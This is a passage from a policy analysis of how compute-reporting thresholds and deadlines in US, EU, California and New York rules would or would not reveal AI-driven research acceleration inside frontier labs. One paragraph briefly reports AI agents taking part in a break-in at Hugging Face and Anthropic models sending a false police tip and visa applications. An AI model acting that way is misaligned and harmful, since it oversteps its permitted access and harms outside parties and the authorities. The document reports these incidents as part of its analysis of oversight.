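Denain and Wu also warn that they measured spending, not FLOP. Chips sit idle more often during experiments, while researchers fix failed jobs or wait for the next one to start. If experiments used half as much of their chips' capacity as final runs, final runs that took 10% of the spending would account for about 18% of the FLOP, which is still a small minority.

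Labs behind the leaders might spend relatively more on final runs, because they can copy methods that others have tested. MiniMax fits this pattern but Z.ai doesn't, and three companies are too few to settle the question. If the pattern is real, a rule about large runs would cover the smallest share of research at the labs closest to automating research.

A lab's largest training run can also shrink while its research computing grows. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used less compute for GPT-5's final training run than for GPT-4.5's, even though its spending on research compute was projected to rise from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025. A regulator who had only the two training totals might have concluded that OpenAI was slowing down. Epoch AI expected the next flagship model to use more compute again, so the drop was probably temporary.

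Judging by public figures, labs seem to have divided their 2025 compute fairly evenly between research and customers. OpenAI committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget according to Epoch AI. That implies a 2025 budget of about $17 billion, and the projected $9 billion for research is slightly more than half of it. At Anthropic, research may have taken about 60%. Epoch AI estimated $4.1 billion for research compute and $2.7 billion for inference from press reports of the company's own projections.

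Anthropic has gone further than these estimates by publishing its own measurement of how much research compute its AI systems use. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that labs track how much AI research AI performs, how well people oversee AI agents, and how labs allocate their compute. From 13 to 20 July 2026, AI-driven research used about 12% of the company's research compute, and safety work about 6%, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026).

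Twelve percent seems small beside the speed-up Anthropic believed it was getting from AI assistance at the time. Its private risk report, which covered events up to 15 July, put that speed-up at just under a factor of two. But the two figures may not describe the same activity. The 12% covers what Anthropic calls "AI-led" research, so it may leave out projects in which a person was in charge and models did much of the work. It also covers only one week. If research still took 60% of Anthropic's compute, as it may have done in 2025, AI-led research took only about 7% of the company's total. An outsider could easily miss a change of that size in a figure for the whole lab.

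### A lab with a million chips

The hypothetical lab from earlier sections, with ten times the capacity of a cluster reportable under the 2024 US proposal, can be worked through in full. Suppose it has a million chips, each with a top speed of 10^15 FLOP per second, and achieves 40% of that speed on average. Together the chips perform

10^6 × 10^15 × 0.4 = 4 × 10^20 FLOP per second.

If the lab used all its chips for one training run, it would pass the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP in about seven hours and the American threshold of 10^26 FLOP in about 2.9 days. In 90 days it could perform about 3.1 × 10^27 FLOP, enough for 31 runs at the American threshold.

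The lab could instead use those 90 days to run about 3,100 experiments of 10^24 FLOP each. Each would be substantial, occupying 10,000 chips for almost three days, and 20 of them would use as much compute as training GPT-4 did. But none would be reportable as a training run on its own, because each would use only a hundredth of the American threshold and a tenth of the European one.

The calculation assumes how many chips the lab has, how fast they are, how much of that speed it achieves and how large its experiments are. The number of chips is realistic, since Epoch AI estimates from OpenAI's disclosed electric power that the company has the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100s. The assumed speed is close to that of an H100. Achieving 40% of that speed may be too high an assumption for a whole lab. Denain and Wu assume 15% to 35% for pre-training on the H800, a related chip with slower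 memory and links. At 20%, every run would take twice as long, and the lab could complete 15 threshold-sized runs in the quarter. The size of experiments is the least certain number, and a real lab would run many sizes at once. At 40% and 10^22 FLOP per experiment, the total would be about 311,000 experiments.

No lab would devote all its compute to experiments, so the table shows two ways of dividing the quarter's 3.1 × 10^27 FLOP. The first is the split assumed earlier for the lab's spring. The second follows Epoch AI's estimate of OpenAI's 2024 spending and assumes that a dollar buys the same amount of compute in each use.

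| Use of compute | Spring split | OpenAI's 2024 split |
|---|---|---|
| Customers | 1.6 × 10^27 | 0.8 × 10^27 |
| Final training runs | 0.8 × 10^27 | 0.2 × 10^27 |
| Agents, experiments and other research | 0.8 × 10^27 | 2.1 × 10^27 |

The spring split gives a high estimate of how much a rule about large runs would catch, because it puts half of the lab's research compute into one reportable run. Under the 2024 split, final runs use about 7% of the lab's compute, and other research uses more than nine times as much.

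Based on the spring figures, when the lab shifts chips from serving customers to running agents in the summer, its automated research gains another 8 × 10^26 FLOP. That increase is as large as the reportable training run, but the lab doesn't have to report it.

### Models built in stages

A training run is also harder to define than these calculations imply, because labs build models in stages. In reinforcement learning, most of the computing is inference, since the model has to generate every attempt that gets scored. A lab may also distil a smaller model from a larger one, or fine-tune a model several times after release.

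Suppose a lab pre-trains a model with 6 × 10^25 FLOP, partly on synthetic data that a larger in-house model generated. It then uses reinforcement learning, followed by several rounds of fine-tuning. The next table shows how three sets of rules would count this work.

| Stage | FLOP | US proposal, 2024 | EU guidelines | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 6 × 10^25 | Counted | Counted | Counted |
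| Reinforcement learning | 3 × 10^25 | Unclear if added | Counted | Counted |
| Later fine-tuning | 2 × 10^25 | Unclear if added | Counted | Counted |
| Writing the synthetic data | 2 × 10^25 | Probably not counted | Counted | Not mentioned |
| Training the larger model | 4 × 10^26 | A separate run | Not counted | A separate model |
| Total for the smaller model | | 0.6 or 1.1 × 10^26 | 1.3 × 10^26 | 1.1 × 10^26 |

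The model is above the threshold in California but might be below it under the US proposal, depending on whether its training stages count as one run. The FRONTIER Act would count its compute much as California does. The total is highest in the EU, but this changes only the number in the notice, because pre-training alone is well above the 10^25 threshold.

The American proposal treats synthetic data differently because it defines a training run as a process in which a model learns from data. Generating data for another model is probably not part of that process. In reinforcement learning, a model also generates text to learn from, but it does so during training, so that compute probably would count. Two labs could therefore use the same amount of compute to generate text and report different totals. The EU's approach of counting both is better, though it requires a lab to track compute it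 may have used months before training began.

The larger model matters more than any of these differences. It used three times as much compute as everything else combined, and the lab might never sell it. Of the three sets of rules, only the US proposal would clearly have required the lab to report that compute.

A FLOP total can also understate how much of a lab's computing capacity a training stage occupies. Denain and Wu assume that reinforcement learning uses chips much less efficiently than pre-training, though they put its utilization at 5% to 20% in one place and 1% to 10% in another. At 10% utilization, the 3 × 10^25 FLOP of reinforcement learning in the example would need as much chip time as 9 × 10^25 FLOP of pre-training at 30%. As labs shift from pre-training to reinforcement learning, their reported totals could grow more slowly than the number of chips they use for training.

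Even the speed of a chip depends on how precisely it calculates. Denain and Wu put the H800's top speed at 9.89 × 10^14 FLOP per second with 16-bit numbers and 1.513 × 10^15 with less precise 8-bit numbers. A cluster of 80,000 such chips would have a top speed of 7.9 × 10^19 with 16-bit numbers, which is below the 2024 cluster threshold, and 1.2 × 10^20 with 8-bit numbers, which is above it. A rule has to specify the precision for companies' figures to be comparable.

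If a rule counts every stage of training towards one running total, a model crosses the threshold only once, however often the lab fine-tunes it. According to *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, California's vetoed bill, SB 1047, would instead have treated a covered model as a new one if a developer fine-tuned it with more than 3 × 10^25 operations.

Requiring labs to report each round of improvement as a new model would help officials track acceleration. If a lab improved the same base model every 12 weeks, then every eight, then every four, using 4 × 10^25 FLOP each time, its reports would show the shrinking gaps. The gaps would give officials a reason to ask what had changed, though they would not prove that agents were responsible. An improvement that used less compute would not appear in the reports.

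Adding up running totals across models also counts any shared training more than once. If a lab makes five versions of a base model that took 3 × 10^26 FLOP, and uses another 10^25 to train each, every version has a total of 3.1 × 10^26. The five totals add up to 15.5 × 10^26, but the lab used only 3.5 × 10^26. Denain and Wu avoid this error by counting a base model once. To work out how much training a lab had done, a regulator would need the lab to report the base model's compute separately.

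### Training in several places

So far, the example has assumed that the million chips are all in one place. Including cooling and other equipment, each chip would need somewhat more than a kilowatt, so together they would use more than a gigawatt, about the output of a large nuclear reactor. Few sites have enough power, land or buildings for that, and a lab may be able to expand sooner by using several smaller sites.

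A single training run can also span several sites. Each site trains its own copy of the model on a different part of the data, and the sites regularly exchange updates to keep the copies the same. This is harder than training in one building because long-distance links carry less data and have longer delays. But Google has done it since at least 2023, when it trained the largest of its first Gemini models across several data centres.

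Location makes no difference to a rule based on total training compute. A run of 3 × 10^26 FLOP is above the American threshold whether the lab performs it in one building or four, although a lab that uses four has to add up the compute from each.

A rule based on clusters depends much more on where the chips are. If the example lab's chips were split equally among four sites, each site would have a top speed of 2.5 × 10^20 operations per second. That is above the 2024 proposal's threshold of 10^20, so each site would be reportable by itself, and the government could have added the four figures together. If the chips were split equally among 20 sites, each would have only half the threshold speed, and the sites would be reportable only if the links between them made them a single cluster. Since agents and small experiments don't need such links, a rule meant to measure research capacity would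 have to count all the chips a lab controls, wherever they are and however they are connected.

Labs already spread their work in this way for ordinary business reasons. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) describes software that Anthropic built to decide which jobs run on which chips. The company uses chips from Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD across several cloud providers. According to its share prospectus, this lowers costs and makes it less dependent on any one supplier. Anthropic also rents Nvidia chips from SpaceX and is starting to lease data centres that partners will build and manage. A regulator who looked only for one giant cluster would get a poor idea of the company's resources.

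### Would total capacity be a better measure?

A regulator might avoid these difficulties by tracking a lab's total chips instead of its individual runs. Data centres are large, expensive and slow to build, so a lab can hardly hide that it has acquired a million chips. Epoch AI used satellite images of a Microsoft data centre in Arizona, among other evidence, to estimate how many chips had trained GPT-4.5. It also follows construction through permits and other public records, which it regards as an early signal of how fast the capacity for AI development is growing.

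Filings by companies that sell shares to the public are another source. Anthropic's prospectus, published on 26 October 2026, shows that it spent $8.945 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of the year, up from $2.334 billion in the same period of 2025 (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense*, 2026). Forlini puts the second quarter alone at $5.6 billion. Josh You's *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* puts the third quarter at nearly $10 billion.

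The public has therefore learned more about the growth of Anthropic's compute from rules that protect investors than from any AI law. Quarterly accounts also arrive more often than the EU's notices. But they measure money, and a lab's costs can rise because chips become more expensive or a new contract starts. Anthropic's commitments of $542 billion to $567 billion for future compute and infrastructure are an even weaker guide to its present capacity, since some contracts begin as late as 2031.

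Better information about total capacity would help officials work out why a lab's progress had sped up. If its models began improving twice as fast while its capacity grew at the usual rate, officials could largely rule out additional chips as the cause. They would need an independent measure of how fast the models were improving, and they would still have to determine whether AI systems or human researchers were responsible. A capacity figure would also set an upper limit on how much automated research the lab could be doing.

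Fast growth in capacity would be weak evidence of acceleration, because compute was growing quickly long before labs automated much of their work. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* cites research showing that the compute used to train notable models grew four- to fivefold a year between 2010 and May 2024, when AI systems did little of the research. Anthropic's compute spending is growing at a similar rate, about fourfold a year, though spending and training compute are different measures.

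Capacity also doesn't measure how the chips are used, so the figure for the example lab would not change with its summer shift. A satellite image may not even identify the company using them. SpaceX, for example, rents capacity to both Anthropic and Google, so officials who counted the chips in its data centres would also need its contracts to know who was using them.

It is also unclear which chips belong in a lab's total. Amazon, Google and Microsoft offer OpenAI's and Anthropic's models to their own customers. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*, Anthropic pays for the chips and counts all the revenue as its own, whereas before 2026 OpenAI did not pay for the chips and counted only 20% of the revenue. Two labs with identical operations could therefore report very different totals. For measuring research, it may be best to count only the chips a lab could move to other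 work, since it may not be able to run experiments on the servers a cloud company uses for its own customers.

A government could avoid much of this guesswork by asking labs how they divide their compute. In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) say that companies could track this division fairly easily and that governments might collect the figures confidentially. Anthropic's measurement for July shows that at least one lab can produce such figures, and the software that assigns each job to a chip probably records much of the data needed.

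Chan and colleagues suggest that governments might combine the answers into industry-wide figures. This would protect commercial secrets, but it would also make the figures much less useful for detecting acceleration at one company. If one of five equally large labs raised the share of its compute used for automated research from 10% to 20%, the industry average would rise only from 10% to 12%.

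## How long can a model speed up research inside a lab before a report is due?

California has the most explicit rule on in-house use now in force. Under that rule, a lab can use a new model for up to about three months before its next regular report to the state. If the lab then runs many more copies of the same model, no law clearly requires it to report the increase when it happens. The public has often learned about in-house models sooner than these rules required, mostly because labs chose to announce them.

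### Why in-house use leaves few traces

Once a model is on sale, customers complain about it, researchers test it and journalists compare it with its rivals, whether or not its developer wants them to. None of this evidence exists for a model that only staff use. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo et al., 2025) predicted that the most advanced AI systems would first run inside the companies that built them, and that some might never leave. Its reasoning is mainly economic. AI researchers are a lab's scarcest and most valuable workers, so a model that can do their job may be worth more to the lab as a researcher than as a product. The lab with the best model would gain the most from using it internally, and might release less to protect its lead.

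Kwon and Casper identify three gaps in the rules that make this harder to detect: unclear scope, checks at fixed points and unequal information. The dispute over whether the EU's AI Act covers in-house models is an example of unclear scope. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a federal bill introduced in September 2025, has a similar problem. It would require developers of advanced systems to hand over code, training data and model weights on request, and would ban them from deploying a system without complying. But it defines deployment as giving access to someone outside the company, so the ban would not apply to a model kept in-house.

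Checks at fixed points suit products that are updated in distinct versions. Customers want a product to keep working the same way, which discourages constant changes. A lab, however, can alter its own research model every day. In Kwon and Casper's example, a lab assesses a model in January, then spends February fine-tuning it and connecting it to new tools. By March the model may be much more capable, although no single change seemed large enough to report. A lab can also split one assessed model into several variants and develop each separately.

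Companies know more than agencies do about their own models, which makes both of the other gaps worse. An agency usually has to show that its rules cover a company before it can demand documents, but the facts it needs, such as training compute and how the company uses a model, are in those documents. Kwon and Casper contrast this with nuclear power, where government inspectors work on site and see monitoring data as it arrives. Officials will learn from New York's register of large developers which companies to ask, but not which models those companies use internally.

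Kwon and Casper also argue that a model may move gradually from experiment to everyday use without a clear moment of deployment, but Anthropic recorded an exact deployment date for one of its most important recent models.

### How long recent models worked in-house

That model was Claude Mythos Preview. In its system card, a document describing a model's abilities and risks, Anthropic writes that early signs during training worried it enough to hold a 24-hour safety review before widespread internal use, which it had never done before. Staff got the first early version on 24 February 2026. Anthropic published the card on 7 April, according to *Overview*, a wiki about it, so the model had been in use internally for 42 days. Even then, Anthropic let only a few outside partners use the model, to defend computer systems.

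The *Claude Mythos Preview System Card* describes staff using the model quite broadly in their work during those six weeks, often with more access and less human supervision than they had given earlier models. The most capable model discussed in Anthropic's February risk report was the older Claude Opus 4.6. METR, an outside evaluator, did not add an early version of Mythos Preview to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, its public record of model abilities, until 8 May, 73 days after staff began using it.

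GPT-6.1 Astra may never be available outside OpenAI. The company confirmed on 28 September that it would not release the model, which "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). OpenAI doesn't appear to have published the date its staff started using it.

The models behind the autumn's results in mathematics and computer science are only slightly easier to date. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, published on 6 October, credits an "internal frontier model" and links to the company's earlier solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow. *Yes, Claude can do Nine Loops* (von Hippel, 2026), a guest post for Anthropic, links to an 8 September news article about AI solving a Millennium Prize problem, a group that includes Navier–Stokes. If both refer to the same result,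 the model was in use at least four weeks before the October release, and perhaps much longer.

Anthropic was using an unreleased research model by late August. *How Claude is uplifting biomolecular modeling* (Anthropic, 2026), published on 17 September, reports that the model spent just under four weeks speeding up more than 30 programs that scientists use to study proteins and other biological molecules. It made them about four times as fast on average. In October, two computer scientists published a proof, produced by an internal Anthropic model, that overturned two standard assumptions about how quickly computers can solve certain problems. The public record doesn't show whether the same model worked on both projects, or when work on either began.

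Mythos Preview is therefore the only one of these models for which the full length of the wait is public. For the others, the available dates give at best a minimum. The six weeks for Mythos Preview covers only the time until Anthropic announced it.

### More copies of the same model

Once a lab has reported a model, it can greatly increase the amount of research the model does without training it further, either by giving one copy longer to think about a problem or by running more copies at once. A training threshold doesn't count this work, because it is inference. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Mehta Moreno et al., 2026) cites a 2025 paper by the philosopher Toby Ord for the point that extra inference can raise a model's effective capabilities far beyond what its training compute would suggest.

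OpenAI's mathematics release shows that valuable inference can need little compute. The company gave its model about 4,000 open problems and published results on 372 of them, 63% of which were full solutions. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) estimates very roughly that each result took 1 to 20 million tokens (the words or parts of words that a model processes) and cost $100 to $1,000.

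A common rule of thumb is that a model needs two FLOP per parameter for each token. If OpenAI's model uses a trillion parameters at a time, and every one of the 4,000 attempts took 20 million tokens, the total would be

4,000 × 2 × 10^7 × 2 × 10^12 = 1.6 × 10^23 FLOP.

That is about 1/600 of the 10^26 FLOP threshold in American rules. The whole project would have fallen far below the threshold even if those rules counted inference.

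The same rule of thumb gives a rough estimate of how many agents the hypothetical lab from earlier sections gains in its summer shift. The lab moves about 8 × 10^26 FLOP a quarter from customers to automated research. Suppose it spends a tenth of this on running agents and the rest on their experiments. An agent that writes 50 tokens a second continuously for 90 days, using a model of the same size, needs about 8 × 10^20 FLOP, so the lab could run about 100,000 more agents. The true number would probably be lower, because agents also use compute to read files, and chips are often less efficient when generating text than when training. At a quarter of the assumed efficiency, the lab would still gain about 25,000 agents.

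Running those agents would not count toward any of the training thresholds if they only designed experiments and wrote code. If they wrote training data for another model, the EU would count the compute they used toward that model. The EU's Code of Practice calls for a new evaluation after certain changes in inference compute, according to Kwon and Casper. It is unclear whether running more agents counts as such a change, and an evaluation doesn't automatically lead to a report.

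The usual definition of internal deployment can also miss this kind of growth because it excludes models on sale. Charnock and colleagues use a broader definition, which includes such a model if the lab also uses it for important internal work such as AI research. The broader definition is better for tracking acceleration because a lab could get most of its extra research from a model it already sells.

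### When the reports fall due

To compare the deadlines, suppose the hypothetical lab trains its new model from 1 April to 30 June, gives it to staff on 1 July and releases it on 12 August, after the same 42 days in-house as Mythos Preview. The lab sells in the EU, has signed the Code of Practice and sends its state summaries at the end of each quarter. New York's law is in force, and Kwon and Casper explain that it requires large developers to send quarterly summaries much like California's.

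| Rule | First report on the model | First account of its in-house use | Next account |
|---|---|---|---|
| US proposal, 2024 (abandoned) | Mid-October of the previous year | About mid-August, if officials ask | About mid-November, if officials ask |
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Mid-April | 12 August | None scheduled |
| California's SB 53 | 12 August | 30 September | 31 December |
| New York's RAISE Act | 12 August | 30 September | 31 December |
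| Voluntary federal testing | 13 July at the earliest | None | None |

The US proposal and the EU's rules would require the earliest reports, but those reports would disclose only that the lab was training a large model. The date of the US report assumes the lab had planned the run six months ahead. Federal testers could receive the model itself up to 30 days before release.

The EU receives its account of in-house use before California does, but only because the lab releases the model in August. If the lab kept the model in-house, the EU might never receive that account and federal testers would have no release to prepare for, but the California summary would still be due on 30 September. California's rule is therefore most useful for the models that are hardest to observe from outside, though officials still have to wait 91 days.

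How soon a later change is reported also depends on when it happens. If the lab doubled its agents on 1 August, it could report this two months later, in its September summary for California. If it doubled them on 1 October, the next summary would be three months away and no EU report would be scheduled. Under Illinois's yearly audits, a change could go undiscovered for about a year.

Requiring labs to report before they start using a model in-house would remove the delay before the first report, though officials would still need regular updates afterwards. Stix and colleagues recommend that labs prepare a system card at that point and share it with selected government agencies. Anthropic's 24-hour review of Mythos Preview suggests that a lab can identify when in-house use begins.

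### How much can change during the wait

METR's time horizons give a rough idea of how quickly such a report goes out of date. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person needs, at which METR predicts the model will succeed half the time. To estimate it, METR gives the model many tasks, mostly in software, and fits a curve relating its success rate to the time people took. A model with a two-hour horizon usually finishes two-hour tasks several times faster than a person does.

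In November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues found that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. At that rate, they would grow by a factor of 2^(t/3.6) in t months, which is about 1.3 over the six weeks Mythos Preview spent in-house, 1.8 over three months and 10 over a year. The summary a California official reads at the end of a quarter might describe a model with little more than half the time horizon of the lab's newest one.

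The doubling time seems fairly reliable. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reworked the analysis to allow for uncertainty in how long people need for each task, and the doubling time moved by less than 10% in every version. If the same margin applies to the November figure, the time horizon would grow by a factor of 1.7 to 1.9 during a three-month wait. The horizons themselves were much less certain, and one plausible kind of error could change them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR had used more skilled people for the harder tasks, which might also affect the doubling time.

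A more serious objection is that these tasks are tidier than real research. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared forecasts with data OpenAI and Google published about their internal AI use. For the length of task that models completed 80% of the time, estimates extrapolated from METR's chart were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. OpenAI's figure also grew far more slowly between June and October than the extrapolation implied.

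For a reporting delay, the difference in growth rate matters more than the difference in horizon length. If horizons in real research grow more slowly, officials who wait three months miss less growth than the factor of 1.8 suggests. Naam's comparison depends partly on an extrapolation from a different index of capability, so it doesn't overturn METR's own measurements. But METR also warns that agents do worse on messier tasks, so 1.8 is probably too high for everyday research at a lab.

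The factor also doesn't measure acceleration, because a horizon that keeps doubling every 3.6 months shows fast but steady progress. And doubling a model's horizon doesn't double the speed of a lab's research.

### News that arrives sooner

One objection is that officials rarely have to wait for the scheduled report, because news gets out in other ways. Early release is the best example. A lab that reports every three months and starts using a model at a random point in that period will report on it about 45 days later on average. Anthropic described Mythos Preview to the public after 42 days. Labs also revealed capable in-house models through the autumn's scientific results, though no law required them to, presumably because they wanted the credit.

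System cards have included estimates of acceleration. Mowshowitz notes that the card for Claude Opus 5.5, published about six weeks before his November article, estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times. A later card for a Haiku model gave about 1.7, and METR's estimate was about 1.9 when it added data from newer unreleased models. A careful reader of the public documents would have known most of the answer before METR published.

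Incidents can reveal models that a lab doesn't plan to release. The public learned of OpenAI's research prototype because it took part in the break-in at Hugging Face, and METR later investigated how the agents had behaved, reasoned and worked together. OpenAI also published a short report on a breach of its own research infrastructure on 19 July, which *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026) linked to in November. But the public learns of a model this way only when something goes wrong, and the false police tip and visa applications by Anthropic's models took months to reach the authorities.

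There seems to be no public case of a whistleblower using the new state laws to reveal acceleration. Employees raised concerns in July, when more than 1,300 people signed the open letter on pacing AI development, but they gave no figures for any one lab. Kwon and Casper point out that a whistleblower has to recognise a problem, understand why it matters to regulators and accept a risk to their career. They also found no whistleblower protections in New York's law, whereas California's law has them.

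Early news can also be wrong or incomplete about how much a model is speeding up research. In April, Anthropic acknowledged that Mythos Preview's abilities were above the previous trend, but attributed the gain to factors other than AI speeding up its research. It was less confident of this than it had been for any earlier model. Staff had reported that the model made them four times as productive on average, according to Charnock and colleagues, but such reports are weak evidence. In its May review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR criticised an earlier staff survey for its sample size, framing and coarse questions.

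A lab's released models can also give a misleading picture of its progress. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic's unreleased models rule out an explanation that someone who saw only the public models could argue for, that capability jumped once, with Mythos, and progress otherwise continued at its old pace. dprkay, who redrew METR's chart in several ways, agreed that a single jump could not explain the data, but thought a jump followed by a more moderate acceleration, to about 1.6 times the earlier pace, fitted quite well. Two of the unreleased versions differed from public models of the same date by only about three weeks of progress, so releases may sometimes be nearly up to date.

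All of this depends on labs continuing to release models and write about them. Stix and colleagues expect competition to make labs do this less, and safety problems can also interrupt it. OpenAI decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra, whose release would have triggered several of these reports. The rules didn't require OpenAI to stop using the model in its own research, and it doesn't appear to have said whether it stopped.

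## Would progress from better algorithms show in compute reports?

A compute report contains the number of operations a lab used. A lab that finds a better training method can build a stronger model with the same compute, and the figure it reports won't change. If AI agents speed up research mainly by finding such methods, a regulator could receive accurate totals every quarter and still miss the acceleration. The totals are more useful when compared with a measure of the models' abilities, but none of the laws described so far requires officials to make that comparison.

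### Effective compute

Researchers put compute and better methods on one scale with a quantity called effective compute:

effective compute = A × T

Here T is physical training compute in FLOP, and A is algorithmic efficiency, which equals 1 in the base year. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) defines A as the inverse of the compute a lab needs to reach a given level of capability. If a lab can match an old model with a third of the compute, A has tripled.

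Suppose a lab trains a model with 3 × 10^26 FLOP and repeats the run a year later with the latest methods. The second run's effective compute is 9 × 10^26 FLOP if efficiency has tripled and 3 × 10^27 if it has risen tenfold. Either way, the lab reports 3 × 10^26 FLOP in both years.

Tests of the two models would show the difference. Using Epoch AI's data, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index rises by about 6.5 points for every 2.7-fold increase in training compute. If efficiency has the same effect as compute, tripling efficiency would add about 7 points, and a tenfold increase would add about 15. A lab that also made its second run 4.5 times as large, roughly the long-term trend, would gain another 10 points. If efficiency tripled, the increase in reported compute would account for 10 points of the lab's 17-point gain.

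An official who had both the test scores and the compute totals could estimate the efficiency gain. Economists estimate productivity growth similarly, as the output growth that extra inputs don't explain. Cunningham and colleagues say the main weakness of current estimates of algorithmic progress is that outsiders are unsure how much compute labs have used since 2024. Compute reports would supply that number.

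The answer would be rough because the EU allows a 30% margin of error. Two notices of 3.0 × 10^26 FLOP could describe runs whose true sizes differ by a factor of almost two. An official who saw a 7-point gain between them could conclude only that efficiency had risen by a factor of 1.6 to 5.6. The official also wouldn't know whether people or AI systems had found the improvements.

Better algorithms can also make inference more efficient. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) uses "effective compute" to mean the research that AI systems can do with a given amount of physical compute. If a lab finds a way to run its agents with a third of the FLOP, the same chips can run three times as many agents. A report of the lab's inference compute would not show that increase, just as a report of its training compute would not show better training methods.

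### How fast do algorithms improve?

The best-known estimate for language models is from Anson Ho and colleagues' *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024). They analysed hundreds of models and found that efficiency had doubled about every eight months. Between 2012 and 2023 it rose by a factor of about 22,000.

Several later estimates are similar. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* compares three, including a guess by Anthropic's Dario Amodei, and they imply that the compute needed for a given result halves every six to eight months. Estimates for everything a lab does, including post-training, vary more. Cunningham and colleagues list one of 3.5-fold a year and another of tenfold. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* lists the rate of progress in post-training as one of the big open problems.

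The main dispute is whether the gains depend on the size of the training run. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) tested this by training small models and removing known improvements one at a time. Most of the improvements cut the compute needed by less than half. Together, they made a modern model 7.9 times as efficient as an LSTM, the older type of neural network that transformers replaced. Multiplying the separate gains would have predicted a factor of 21.7.

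Gundlach and colleagues then trained LSTMs and transformers at several sizes. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach an easy target, and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. By extending these trends to the compute budgets of 2023, they could account for a total efficiency gain of about 3,360-fold. In logarithmic terms, 88% of that gain came from two changes whose benefits grow with scale: the move to transformers and a better balance between model size and training data.

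If this is right, the example of the repeated run exaggerates how much a compute report would miss. Part of what looks like better algorithms is the reward for making runs larger, and a lab that kept its runs at 3 × 10^26 FLOP wouldn't receive it. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the extreme case with the formula

capability = min(A, T) × T

in which a better algorithm helps only until A reaches T. A lab that never increased T could not get beyond T², however good its agents were at inventing algorithms. A regulator watching T would then know the upper limit of the lab's progress.

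I would not rely on that limit, however — the evidence for it is thin.

The largest model Gundlach and colleagues trained had about 29 million parameters, so their figures for large models are extrapolations. Their study also stops at 2023, before reasoning models. Cunningham and colleagues suggest another explanation for the pattern: labs were scaling up, so they looked for algorithms that work well at scale. A lab that was short of compute might look for different ones. It would help to compare how much capability rises at fixed compute budgets of different sizes. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes this comparison but leaves it to future work.

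The measured gain in efficiency also depends on the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues give the example of a series of ever larger models that all use the same modern design. Their efficiency grows by 63% a year when measured against LSTMs, but doesn't grow at all when measured against ordinary transformers. A rule that required labs to report efficiency gains would therefore have to specify the baseline.

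### Better models without larger runs

OpenAI's GPT-5 was a better model than GPT-4.5, although Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that GPT-5's final training run used less compute. A reporting threshold set just below GPT-4.5's total could have covered GPT-4.5 and missed GPT-5.

Such a gain can be large. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that two earlier models, GPT-4o and the reasoning model o3, predicted text about equally well after pre-training but scored 127 and 149 on a capability index. Much of the gain came from reinforcement learning. If the index is Epoch AI's, the slope above implies that 22 points correspond to about a 30-fold increase in training compute. Epoch AI assumed that the additional training for the first o-series models took at most 30% of the original compute.

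### The fall in OpenAI's pretraining loss

In November 2026, OpenAI published figures on how well its models predict text after pre-training alone. Its chief scientist wrote in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) that the figures would show competitors more clearly where OpenAI stood, but that shared safety measures were urgent enough to justify this.

The measure is called log-perplexity or pretraining loss, and lower is better. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) explains it with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The tester gives the model the first three words and records the probability it assigns to "chocolate", then repeats this for every token in a text, takes the negative natural logarithm of each probability and averages the results. A model that gave every correct token a probability of 50% would score 0.69, and a perfect predictor would score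 zero.

OpenAI tested its models on a fixed sample of its own code that it had kept out of their training. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, for METR, 2026) fitted two straight lines to the results. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. If a model typically gave the correct token a probability of 45%, its successor a year later would give it 46% at the old rate and about 53% at the new one.

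Some of the change might come from the way OpenAI measured it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, mentions that the sample was small and that, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, OpenAI changed how it divides text into tokens. The philosopher Toby Ord worried that the shape of the graph was an artefact, though Mowshowitz doubts it. Ord also pointed out that newer models train more heavily on code, which would help them on this test. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, found that this probably matters little, at least for models with public weights, because their scores on code, web pages and other text rose and fell together.

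If the fall is real, it has several possible causes. In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) thinks an ordinary explanation should be ruled out first. OpenAI had failed to scale up pre-training for two years, and its president, Greg Brockman, described a model from about March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once. On this account, OpenAI fixed its problems, applied the ideas its researchers had accumulated and caught up on compute. Mowshowitz notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar loss although they were almost three years apart, which fits this explanation.

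Better data is another candidate. Cunningham and colleagues cite Beren Millidge's argument that most algorithmic progress is really progress in data, such as better filtering of the text that models learn from.

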